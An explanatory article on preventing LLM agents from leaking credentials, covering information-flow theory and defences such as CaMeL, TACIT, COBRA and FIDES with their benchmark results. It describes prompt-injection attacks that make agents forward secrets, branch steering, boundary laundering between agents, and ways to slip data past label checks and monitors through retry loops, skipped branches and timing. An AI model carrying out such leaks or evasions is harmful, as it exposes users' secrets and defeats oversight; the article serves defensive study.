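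A program might print 1 if the secret is zero and 2 otherwise. Without the test, a run becomes "print 1" when the secret is zero and "print 2" when it isn't. Neither refers to the secret, so the program passes, although its output reveals whether the secret is zero.

Neither explicit secrecy nor noninterference implies the other, so it isn't quite right to describe explicit secrecy as a weaker form of noninterference, as people often do. A program can satisfy noninterference and still fail explicit secrecy. Suppose it prints the secret if the secret is zero, and otherwise prints 0. It satisfies noninterference because it always prints 0, but it fails explicit secrecy because, without the test, one of its runs becomes "print the secret".

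Explicit secrecy would still rule out many real accidents, such as forgotten print statements that expose access tokens. It offers much less protection against someone who controls what the program does. Schoepe and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring implicit flows is a particular problem with malicious code, because its author can deliberately leak secrets through the program's branches.

### Programs that never finish

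Even tools that track implicit flows usually allow a program to leak information about a secret through whether it finishes. For example, a program could run forever if the key starts with a letter and finish normally otherwise. Termination-insensitive noninterference permits this because it requires two runs that differ only in the secret to produce the same visible results only if both finish.

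Whether a program finishes reveals at most one bit, but Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008) showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that a program can leak more if it produces output along the way. For example, it could print a dot for each number it counts and freeze on reaching the secret. Anyone could then read the secret by counting the dots.

This kind of brute force is quick for a four-digit PIN. But Askarov and colleagues proved that an attacker can't do better, so a long random secret is safe in practice. A program that counted a billion codes a second would need more than a trillion years to go through every code of 16 letters and digits.

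This helps protect payment keys, provided the program stays frozen. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's monitor runs inside an ordinary retry loop that nobody monitors. The loop can try again each time the monitor blocks an action, and whether an attempt is blocked can reveal another bit of the secret. About 95 attempts could therefore reveal a 16-character code.

They also proved a termination-insensitive guarantee for programs that make random choices, written in a small programming language for agents, and checked the proof by computer. The guarantee limits the leak by how often the program fails to finish. If a program failed to finish 2 percent of the time with one key and 4 percent with another, the distributions of its visible results could differ by at most 3 percent, the average of the two rates, on a standard statistical measure. If the program always finished, the distributions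 couldn't differ at all.

Whether to accept termination leaks depends on who wrote the code. *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* (Bay and Askarov) notes that untrusted code calls for the strict rule, which forbids these leaks, while the lenient rule, which allows them, is more practical for code whose programmers won't deliberately exploit them. Neither rule suits a system that mixes both kinds of code.

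### Why a password checker fails

A password checker compares a visitor's guess with a stored password and answers yes or no. If the guess is "tulip", the answer is yes when the stored password is "tulip" and no when it is "heron". The visible output depends on the secret, so the checker violates noninterference. Any useful checker must violate it, since one that satisfied noninterference would give the same answer to a guess whatever the password was.

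Programmers handle such cases with declassification, a deliberate exception that lets a program treat secret data as less secret. Wutschitz and colleagues describe it as a controlled expansion of who may see something. Schoepe and colleagues give the example of a website that logs requests containing users' passwords. The program removes the password from a request, declassifies the rest and writes it to the log. Their version of explicit secrecy with declassification allows explicit flows to add to an outsider's knowledge only where the program declares a release.

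An exception can release more than its author intended. Suppose the shop's assistant may tell customers the last four digits of the card that will receive their refund. If an email can make the assistant look up someone else's order, the exception also releases that person's digits. Robust declassification, which Sabelfeld and Myers credit to Steve Zdancewic and Myers, is meant to prevent this. It requires that an attacker who can influence the system learns no more than one who only watches it. The shop's exception fails this test because the attacker can choose whose digits the assistant reveals.

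Integrity rules need exceptions too, which programmers call endorsement. The shop could mark a customer's order number as trusted after checking its own records to confirm that the order exists and belongs to that customer. The assistant could then use the number for a refund. Garby and colleagues proved that in their language, exceptions to the integrity rules leave the confidentiality guarantee intact. An owner who is too quick to trust an order number may lose money on a bad refund, but the mistake won't weaken the key's protection.

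### Measuring a small leak

Declassification permits a leak but doesn't measure how large it is. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (Phan, 2015) describes how a password checker leaks a little information each time it rejects a guess, because the attacker can rule out that guess. Quantitative information flow measures the leak in bits, as the drop in the attacker's uncertainty.

One wrong guess at a random four-digit PIN leaves 9,999 possibilities, so it reveals

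log<sub>2</sub>(10,000 / 9,999) ≈ 0.00014 bits.

A correct guess reveals all 13.3 bits of the PIN, but happens only once in 10,000 tries. On average, one guess leaks about 0.0015 bits. Sabelfeld and Myers mention a simpler test, which accepts a PIN checker if an attacker's chance of guessing correctly, here 1 in 10,000, is below a chosen threshold.

Another measure, min-entropy, is based on the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before using the checker, that chance is 1 in 10,000. After testing one PIN with the checker, the attacker either knows the secret or guesses from the remaining 9,999, so the overall chance is 2 in 10,000. The chance has doubled, so by this measure the checker leaked one bit. The two measures give very different numbers for the same event, so a claim like "this program leaks less than a bit" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

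A checker that answers only yes or no breaks noninterference, but it isn't dangerous for a long code. Small changes to the checker can make it much worse. If it also revealed the position of the first wrong character, an attacker could work out a 16-character code one character at a time, in at most 62 × 16 = 992 guesses.

Differential privacy, a standard method for protecting people in statistical databases, also allows small leaks. It limits how much the probability of any output can change when one person's data changes. Wutschitz and colleagues note that differential privacy is equivalent to noninterference if the limit is zero and each person may see the data they contributed.

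It is often hard to calculate how much a real program leaks. Phan's method cut the time needed to analyse some programs from the Linux operating system from hours to seconds, but those programs had code that a tool could reason about. A simple upper limit doesn't require reading the code. By the min-entropy measure, a program without randomness can leak at most log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) bits in one run, where *k* is the number of different outputs it can produce. A yes-or-no answer can therefore leak at most one bit. But a paragraph of free text can have more possible versions than there are payment keys, in which case the limit doesn't rule out leaking a whole key.

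## Do dual-model and capability-based designs keep secrets in?

An ordinary agent gives one model everything it needs to leak a key: the key, an email containing a stranger's instructions, and a tool for sending messages. Several designs split these up, so that the model reading the email can't send anything and the model choosing the actions never reads the email.

### Two models and a controller

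*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the best-known dual-model design. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison advises developers to expect it to go rogue at any moment. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between the two. It stores emails and the quarantined model's answers under names such as $VAR1, and the privileged model receives only the names.

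Suppose the shop's owner asks the assistant to handle the latest refund request.

| Step | Privileged model | Quarantined model | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the owner's request and asks for the latest email | Sees nothing | Fetches the email and stores it as $EMAIL |
| 2 | Asks for the order number in $EMAIL | Reads the email and writes an answer | Stores the answer as $ORDER |
| 3 | Asks whether the complaint in $EMAIL is "late", "damaged" or "other" | Reads the email and picks a word | Checks that the answer is one of the three words and passes it on |
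| 4 | Reads "late" and requests a refund on $ORDER | Sees nothing | Fills in the order number and calls the payment service |

The privileged model receives an answer from the quarantined model only in step 3. Willison allows this when the controller can check the answer against a fixed list, because a single approved word cannot contain an instruction.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the payment key, the quarantined model may well follow it. But it has neither the key nor a way to send email, so the most it can do is give false answers. The controller can also hold the key and expose only a name for it, such as PAYMENT_KEY.

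False answers can still do damage. A customer could get the quarantined model to return someone else's order number, and the controller would pass it to the payment service. If the owner asks the assistant to send a report to the address in an email, an attacker who controls the quarantined model's answer can choose who gets the report. Willison also worried that text the quarantined model writes for the user could contain private data encoded as gibberish, along with a promise that pasting it into a website will produce a funny picture.

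Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" and asked for better ideas. It leaves a risk that the user will be tricked, makes assistants harder to build, and loses its protection if a single programming mistake shows raw text to the privileged model.

### CaMeL adds labels and policies

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), from 2025, keeps the two models but adds checks on the values that pass between them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how the privileged model writes a whole Python program before anyone opens the email. For the refund, it might write:

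```
email = get_latest_email("refunds")
order_id = ask_quarantined("What is the order number?", email)
order = look_up_order(order_id)
if order.days_late > 7:
    create_refund(order_id, order.price)
    send_email(order.customer_address, "We have refunded your order.")
```

An interpreter runs the program line by line and records where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities. When the program computes one value from others, the new value inherits their sources and restrictions.

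| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| "We have refunded your order." | The program itself | Anyone |
| `order_id` | The customer's email, through the quarantined model | The owner and the customer |
| `order` | The shop's records, using a number from the email | The owner and the customer |
| The payment key, if the program reads the shop's settings | The settings file | The payment service |

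Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call. A policy for `send_email` could refuse any message containing data that the recipient isn't allowed to read. The assistant then couldn't email the payment key to a customer, even if the privileged model wrote a program to do so. A policy for `create_refund` could require that the order belong to the person who sent the email, which would stop customers from redirecting other people's refunds.

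### What a fixed plan does and doesn't promise

Even without policies, CaMeL has control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The privileged model has already written the refund program, so the customer's email can't add a step to it.

The email can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs and what values go into each call, so control-flow integrity doesn't guarantee secrecy. For example, if the program is written to send a report to "the address in the email", an attacker who controls the email can put in their own address and receive the report without changing the program's planned steps.

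A plan can also be so broad that following it barely restricts the agent. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for each of its tools. Whoever wrote the file could then direct the agent almost as if the two models had not been separated.

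Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking have this problem all the time. Their plans need branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe "branch steering", in which an attacker controls which branch the agent takes by faking what it sees. In one of their attacks, an advert imitated a cookie notice. The plan had a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advert and went to the attacker's website.

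Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tried 74 such attacks on CaMeL-NOVA, the version of CaMeL that Foerster and colleagues built for computer-use agents. Of these, 65 succeeded, compared with 67 against an ordinary agent. Foerster and colleagues had left out CaMeL's policies because a click has no fixed meaning: the same click can open a preview or submit a payment. The result shows that a fixed plan alone does little against this kind of attack, but it doesn't test CaMeL with its policies.

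Zingrillo and colleagues' own system, COBRA, restores the missing checks by inspecting the web requests and tool calls that clicks lead to. For each branch of the plan, the planner lists in advance which sites, operations and values the agent may use. None of 199 attacks succeeded against the full system, while 174 did when the researchers switched off the relevant protection. But in 30 cases that the researchers checked by hand, the planner wrote one limit that blocked a legitimate operation and one that allowed an unauthorised one. COBRA also can't inspect data that leaves by other routes, such as a desktop email program.

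### How secrets can get past CaMeL's labels

CaMeL's policies work only if the labels are right, and Garby and colleagues found cases where they are wrong. In one, an assistant looks after a bank account. CaMeL refuses to run a program that emails a stranger if the balance is above some threshold, because the decision to send depends on a secret. But a program can use Fenton's trick of skipping an assignment to record in a variable whether the balance is above the threshold. The variable stays labeled public, so CaMeL lets the program use it to decide whether to send the email.

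They also found that inserting an untrusted value into longer text makes CaMeL treat it as trusted. This threatens payments more directly than secrets. If a program built a payment reference from a customer's words, a policy meant to keep those words out of payments might let them through.

CaMeL's privileged model writes its program without seeing the data, so the program often crashes. CaMeL then gives the model an error message and asks for a new program. This retry loop can leak a key one bit at a time. The interpreter starts each attempt with fresh labels, even though the new program depends on what went wrong in the last one. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit the leak, but without any formal guarantee.

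Garby and colleagues fixed this by having their own agent test programs on an invented bank account until one works, and only then run that program on the real account. Failures during testing can't reveal anything about the real account because the agent hasn't touched it yet. But the tests don't cover the security rules, so a program that passes them may still stop when it runs on real data.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list further leaks that don't require a wrong label:

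| Leak | How it works | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | The program visits a web page as many times as the secret number, and the page's owner counts the visits | Limit the number of repeats, or combine the visits into one |
| Exceptions | The program crashes only if the secret meets some condition | Return errors as ordinary values, so that the program carries on either way |
| Timing | The program takes longer for some secrets than for others | Make every run take as long as the slowest one |

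Their paper is a short proposal and doesn't test any of these repairs. The last repair would be a burden for an agent, because an agent's slowest run might involve dozens of model calls.

How much these leaks matter depends on who can influence the program. A stranger who only sends an email can't insert a counting loop, because the privileged model writes the program before the agent reads the email. But a hostile user, such as a customer on the shop's website, could ask for a program that leaks. CaMeL, like Willison's original design, assumes that the user is trustworthy.

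### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly use teams of agents, in which a coordinator assigns jobs to specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a team can be insecure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. They asked a coordinator to send a summary of job applicants over Slack. One specialist read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the specialist that sends messages. That specialist treated the request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the outside address.

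The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They prove that any such team with a tool that returns untrusted data is vulnerable to it if agents can pass results to each other in the usual ways.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request in two. The receiving agent's privileged model reads a message containing the instructions. Anything that came from a tool goes into separate named variables, which that model can't read. The interpreter refuses a request if its message depends on a tool's output.

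The researchers tested separate CaMeL agents and multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, with 949 attacks for each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL. The newest models had little room to improve, since without CaMeL GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5 percent. Every test ran without security policies, so multi-CaMeL's perfect score shows that planted text never took control of an agent, but it doesn't show that the agents would keep a secret.

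Peters-Gill and colleagues also respond to the leaks that Garby and colleagues found. They accept that multi-CaMeL has the problem with skipped branches, because it uses the same interpreter. A missed label could let untrusted text into a message, which would break the protection they set out to provide. The retry loop doesn't affect multi-CaMeL, because it never retries a failed program. They also acknowledge that control-flow integrity, unlike noninterference, allows untrusted data to change the agents' visible behavior by affecting which branch they take.

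### TACIT checks the code before it runs

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, which checks a program before it runs, whereas CaMeL tracks values during the run. In TACIT, the agent writes its actions in the programming language Scala, and a type checker rejects code that uses a value in a forbidden way.

In TACIT, a capability is an object that lets code affect the outside world, for example by writing to a file or contacting a server. The type checker works out which capabilities each piece of code uses. Secrets arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent's code can work on the contents only with functions that use no capabilities at all. In a simplified example for the shop:

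```
val key = readClassified("payment-key.txt")
key.map(k => k.length)           // allowed, but the answer is also Classified
key.map(k => outbox.write(k))    // rejected before it runs
```

The last line fails because `outbox` is a capability. If the agent prints the key, the key appears on the user's screen, but the model receives only `Classified(****)`. The agent can also ask a second model that the user trusts, typically one running on the user's computer, to summarise a secret document. The summary is also returned inside the `Classified` wrapper.

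This design should also stop the leak through skipped branches. A program can test whether the key starts with a letter, but the answer stays inside the wrapper, so the program can't use it to decide whether to send an email. TACIT turns errors into ordinary values, which it can also wrap. Someone trustworthy would have to write a refund function that accepts a wrapped key before the shop's assistant could issue a refund.

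Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of API keys and other secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, which gave 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets outright or pretended to have the authority to see them. They ran every trial with and without the wrapper.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrapped | Claude Sonnet 4.6, unwrapped | MiniMax M2.5, wrapped | MiniMax M2.5, unwrapped |
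|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in 120 injection trials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaks in 11 trials with a malicious user | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The wrapper's benefit is clear in MiniMax M2.5's results, but Sonnet leaked so little without the wrapper that its perfect score with it adds only a little evidence. The better reason to trust TACIT is that the checker applies the same rules whichever model wrote the code. Sonnet's improvement on ordinary tasks may not mean much either, because without the wrapper it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

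The researchers counted a leak only if secret text appeared in the agent's output, so the test couldn't detect subtler leaks. TACIT doesn't cover leaks through a program's timing or through whether it finishes. Odersky and colleagues say a timing leak reveals a single bit, but an agent can submit many programs in one session, so it could presumably collect the key one bit at a time.

The checker also can't inspect other programs the agent is allowed to run. Researchers have computer-checked proofs for the type system underlying TACIT, but nobody has yet proved that TACIT's restricted version of Scala provides every guarantee claimed for it.

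### The cost of planning blind

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper that acknowledges that such designs make agents less useful, because they protect an agent by limiting the tasks it can do. The dual-model pattern and CaMeL both work poorly on tasks whose next step depends on something the privileged model hasn't read. If the owner says "do whatever the accountant's email asks", the privileged model can't write a sensible program, because the email it hasn't read might ask for an invoice or a meeting.

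Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failed tasks to planning too early. On a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, though by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Some failures were easy to miss because a specialist that couldn't find data for the requested dates sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the coordinator's program kept running without detecting the mismatch.

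Planning without seeing the data is even harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. The programs that Foerster and colleagues' agent wrote averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo's simpler tools. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. At best, the agent kept 57 percent of the performance that leading models achieve without this restriction. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 39 percent of a set of computer tasks under COBRA, compared with 51 percent as an ordinary agent.

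TACIT mostly avoids this problem because its agent can read ordinary results before writing the next piece of code. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with TACIT than with normal tool calls. The models had to write in an unusual programming style, but at most 8 percent of their code needed another attempt. However, TACIT lets untrusted text influence the agent. An injection can't make the agent reveal a wrapped key, but it could still get an agent that has permission to issue refunds to pay the wrong person.

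### Who writes the policies?

Enforcing policies also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. When Garby and colleagues turned on CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo's banking tasks, the share completed fell from around 70 percent to 37.5 percent. There were only 16 tasks, so the true figures could be quite different, but other researchers have found similar problems. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), attacks on CaMeL succeeded only 1 to 2 percent of the time, but the agents completed only about 13 percent of their tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL allowed 2.5 percent of attacks and completed 27.5 percent of tasks, while a rival defence called PromptArmor allowed 7.5 percent of attacks and completed 90 percent of tasks. CaMeL's low attack rates also overstate its security a little, since an agent that completes few tasks gives attackers less to exploit.

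These figures probably overstate how much protecting a credential reduces task completion. Many of the banking tasks fail because a policy blocks the agent from paying a bill using details from a file that a stranger might have altered. A rule that the payment key may go only to the payment service would rarely block a legitimate task, because none involves sending the key anywhere else. TACIT's results support this, since wrapping the secrets didn't reduce the number of tasks that either model completed.

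Somebody still has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Tallam and Miller expect that a company with hundreds of tools would have duplicated and inconsistent policies, and they recommend keeping shared rules in one place. TACIT has about 1,000 lines of reusable code, and each new set of tools needs a few hundred more. A software company can manage this, but a small shop owner would have to rely on whoever sells the assistant.

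### Asking the user

When a policy blocks something useful, the system can ask the user for permission. Willison doubted in 2023 that this would work, because people who must approve every request soon start clicking "OK" without reading. Tallam and Miller suggest asking less often. An agent could read public or internal information freely, ask for a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files, and require stronger approval for anything irreversible, such as a bank transfer.

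Garby and colleagues let the privileged model grant some exceptions before it saw any untrusted data. This recovered some of the lost tasks, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The exception needed for this task also let the attacker's payment details through.

COBRA's planner asks the user when a request lacks an important detail, such as a delivery address. It asked in 20 of 22 cases where it should have, and it asked no unnecessary questions in 11 cases where the request was complete. When a simulated user typed in the missing detail, COBRA completed 10 of 11 tasks. When the user told it to use the details already on file, it completed none, because it couldn't rule out tampering with the record. It stopped safely every time, but a shop owner would probably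 find the stops annoying, since the address on file is usually right.

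## Can taint tracking follow a secret through a language model?

In an ordinary program, taint tracking can follow a payment key because the code shows where each value goes. If the program copies the key into one draft and the shop's opening hours into another, only the draft with the key is labeled secret. A language model has no such code. It computes every word from everything in its context window, and nobody can reliably say which parts of the context shaped a particular sentence. The safe rule is therefore to give each output the join of all the labels in the context.

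Suppose the shop's assistant has to answer a customer and issue a refund, and along the way it opens a settings file containing the payment key. With S for secret and U for untrusted, the rule works out like this:

| What the assistant has read | Label of everything it writes next | Reply to the customer {U} | Request to the payment service {S} |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's instructions | { } | Allowed | Allowed |
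| The customer's email as well | {U} | Allowed | Blocked |
| The payment key as well | {S, U} | Blocked | Blocked |

After reading the key, the assistant can't even tell the customer that a parcel is on its way, because the software can't determine that this message is unrelated to the key. The rule has some basis, since a PIN in a model's context can leave traces in lists of random numbers the model generates, but an assistant that can't write to anyone is useless to a shop. CaMeL avoids the problem by having its model write a program in advance, so that an interpreter can track each value separately. Other researchers have tried to make labels work for agents that choose each step as they go.

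### How FIDES keeps the context clean

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System). Its model chooses one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent, and the harness does the following on each pass through the loop:

1. It sends the conversation to the model and labels the model's reply with the join of all the labels in the conversation.
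2. If the reply is a tool call, it checks the labels on the call and its arguments against that tool's policy. If the check fails, the tool doesn't run.
3. If the check passes, it runs the tool and labels the result with the join of the labels on the call and on the data the tool read.
4. It adds the result to the conversation. If the result has a stricter label than the conversation, it stores the result in a variable and adds only the variable's name.

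The policies combine two rules. A tool with serious consequences, such as one that moves money, may run only if the model chose to call it without having read untrusted text. A tool that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. For the second rule, FIDES can label each piece of data with a list of permitted readers. When two pieces are combined, only readers on both lists may read the result. If the owner and the payment service may read the key, and the owner and a customer may read an email, only the owner may read a draft based on both.

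An untrusted email stored in a variable doesn't taint the whole session, because the model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. Each argument keeps its own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing text from a stranger in the message body.

Sometimes the model needs information that a variable contains. It can open the variable, but then the conversation takes on the variable's label. It can also query a quarantined model, as in the dual-model pattern, and FIDES stores the answer in a new variable.

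FIDES can also restrict the form of that answer, which limits how many bits it can carry. The answer's type becomes part of its label, so a policy can allow actions based on an untrusted yes-or-no answer that it would block for untrusted free text. The shop's assistant could ask whether an email requests a refund, read the answer "yes" and still be allowed to issue one.

This limit applies to each answer separately, so a policy that accepts such answers about secret data would also need to limit how many the agent can collect.

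### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, with and without injections hidden in the data the agent reads. The attacker knew the agent's tools and told it which ones to call. Against an ordinary agent loop running on GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded. Against FIDES, none succeeded with its policy checks on, and 21 succeeded with them off, because the model could then open an untrusted variable and follow the instructions in it.

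None succeeded against the basic planner with the same checks, either. The checks provide the security, and the variables let the agent complete more tasks despite the checks.

These counts leave out some attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful, including three against FIDES with its checks on. The researchers reviewed them by hand and found, for example, that the benchmark had counted a call even though the policy had blocked it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which ran the FIDES policy on the same benchmark, describes the same scoring flaw.

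More seriously, the researchers chose the labels knowing where the attacks would be. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any injection in the benchmark used it. A developer setting up the shop's assistant wouldn't have that information, and might mark a supplier's price list as trusted. If an attacker had edited the list, FIDES couldn't block the injection.

The checks also stopped agents from completing many legitimate tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

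| Setting | Basic planner, no checks (GPT-4o) | Basic planner, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (o1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

Performance on banking tasks fell sharply, as it did under CaMeL's policies, because many of them involve following instructions in a file. Travel was the exception. Most travel tasks need only tools that the policy allows after the agent has read untrusted text, so the basic planner's performance didn't fall, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, handled the variables much better.

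One of the banking successes is a little worrying. The user had asked the agent to change the account's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the agent looked only at the amounts, decided that a large one was suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision. Controlling which information the agent uses doesn't ensure that it decides well.

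The tests also left out the restricted answer types, which the researchers considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The results therefore don't measure how well those types work.

### Newer models and fewer interruptions

GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with later models, including GPT-5, and argued that the original comparison was unfair to FIDES. Real agents often ask the user before doing anything consequential, so an ordinary agent that completes 99 percent of its banking tasks may interrupt its user constantly. They therefore measured how many tasks each agent could finish without asking for approval.

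They also built a new agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. FIDES doesn't give its model the policies, so the model can open a variable needlessly and have its next call blocked. Prudentia gives the model the labels and policies and requires it to state why it needs to open a variable. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data. If a trustworthy email contains ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each job.

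| Agent (GPT-5) | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed for all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic planner with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The first three figures in the last column are too close to rank, since the basic planner's count varied by about 14 from run to run. Prudentia's advantage is much clearer. It costs more to run, though the amounts are small. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 3.9 cents using Prudentia, 1.5 cents using FIDES and 0.4 cents using the basic planner with labels.

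Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve every legitimate request and stop every injected one. That is optimistic when one approval covers a whole email, because a user who misses a hidden instruction approves it too. They didn't give Prudentia a similar way to release private data in bulk. They argue that whether to disclose something depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve each message separately. This seems right for credentials, which an assistant should almost never send to anyone new.

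GPT-5 is more than a year old, and a current model might do better still. Developers can already try the approach. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft announced in May that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft describes the feature as experimental in its documentation.

### Where a payment key could slip through

FIDES was built mainly to stop injected instructions, and some of its design choices make less sense for protecting a credential. Its threat model treats the operator's system prompt and the user's messages as trusted and public. If the shop's owner put the payment key in the system prompt, the key would have the same label as the opening hours, and no policy would block the model from sending it to a customer.

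An operator can relabel the system prompt as secret, but every later message then inherits that label, as if the assistant had begun by reading the settings file. The labels are useful only if the key enters through a tool that marks it as secret and lets the harness put it in a variable.

FIDES can hide any data whose label is stricter than the conversation's, but in the AgentDojo tests it hid only untrusted data. A key in the owner's settings file is secret but comes from a trusted source, so the harness would have shown it to the model, and therefore to the company running the model.

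The policy for sending email in those tests adds to the problem. It let a message go if either the recipients were allowed to read its contents or the model had read nothing untrusted, on the theory that the user probably wants a message sent if no stranger has influenced the agent. An attacker's email couldn't exploit this, because once the model had read the email, only the check on recipients could let a message through. But if the model had read only trusted text and mistakenly pasted the key into a message to a customer, the policy would have let it go. Microsoft's own *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* suggests planning for such mistakes by assuming that a model could do by accident anything a user could ask it to do.

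FIDES also has a stricter policy that requires both conditions, though the researchers used it only for adding people to calendar events. Without a new design, an operator could apply this policy to every tool that sends data, and could hide secret data as well as untrusted data.

Two gaps would remain. FIDES normally checks tool calls but not the agent's replies to its user. That is reasonable when the user owns the key, but on the shop's website the user is a customer, so the operator would have to check replies as well. FIDES also guarantees only explicit secrecy, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may learn something about a secret that influenced the choice. Noninterference would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

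### Labelling only the inputs that mattered

Much of the trouble comes from assuming that everything in the context affected the output. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed finding a smaller set of inputs that leads to a similar answer, then generating the answer again from those inputs alone. The new answer needs only those inputs' labels. If the assistant can write "your parcel is on its way" without the key in its context, the sentence doesn't need to be marked as secret.

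It is hard to find the right inputs without much extra computation. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, estimate that the earlier method needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of labels. Their system, RTBAS, uses a screener to pick out the parts of the conversation that matter for the next step and redacts the rest. If the remaining labels break a policy, it asks the user to confirm the tool call.

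The researchers built two screeners. One is a second language model that labels each part of the conversation as relevant or not. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores as estimates of how strongly each part of the input affected the output. These scores aren't available from commercial models, so the researchers calculated them by running the same text through a small open model.

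The scores help distinguish relevant from irrelevant data, but not reliably. In traces from GPT-4o and Claude, between 74 and 86 percent of the scores for irrelevant data were below 0.2. For data that a tool call depended on, 14 percent of the scores were below 0.2 with GPT-4o, but 44 percent were with Claude. A cutoff at 0.2 would therefore have missed nearly half of the relevant data in the Claude traces, which is presumably why the researchers trained a network to interpret the scores.

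RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that broke its policies and lost less than 2 percent of task completion. That looks far better than FIDES, but RTBAS can ask the user to confirm a call, which may explain part of the difference. In a separate test of accidental leaks, RTBAS ran the same calls without asking as a perfect screener would have in all but one task.

If the screener wrongly decides that the key is irrelevant, redaction keeps the model from seeing or copying it, so the likely result is a failed task rather than a leak. But RTBAS gives up the guarantee that the secret has no influence, because the screener reads the secret before deciding what to redact. The secret can therefore affect which information the model receives and what the model does. An attacker may also be able to write text that misleads the screener, which is also a learned model.

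Other researchers keep the strict rule but make it less disruptive, without having to guess what influenced the model. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that identifies what would make a blocked call acceptable, such as a missing step or approval from someone with the right authority. *Flowsh* (2026) labels the commands an agent runs on a computer and keeps the labels attached to files between sessions. If a command copies a key into a file, the file is still labelled secret when an agent opens it a week later. With a user who always made the right decision, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a loosely configured sandbox on office-type tasks, and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

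### Looking for leaks after the fact

If labels are too blunt to use while an agent works, software can examine the record of its work afterwards. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which checks whether information from a chosen source, such as a web page, reached a sensitive action, such as sending an email.

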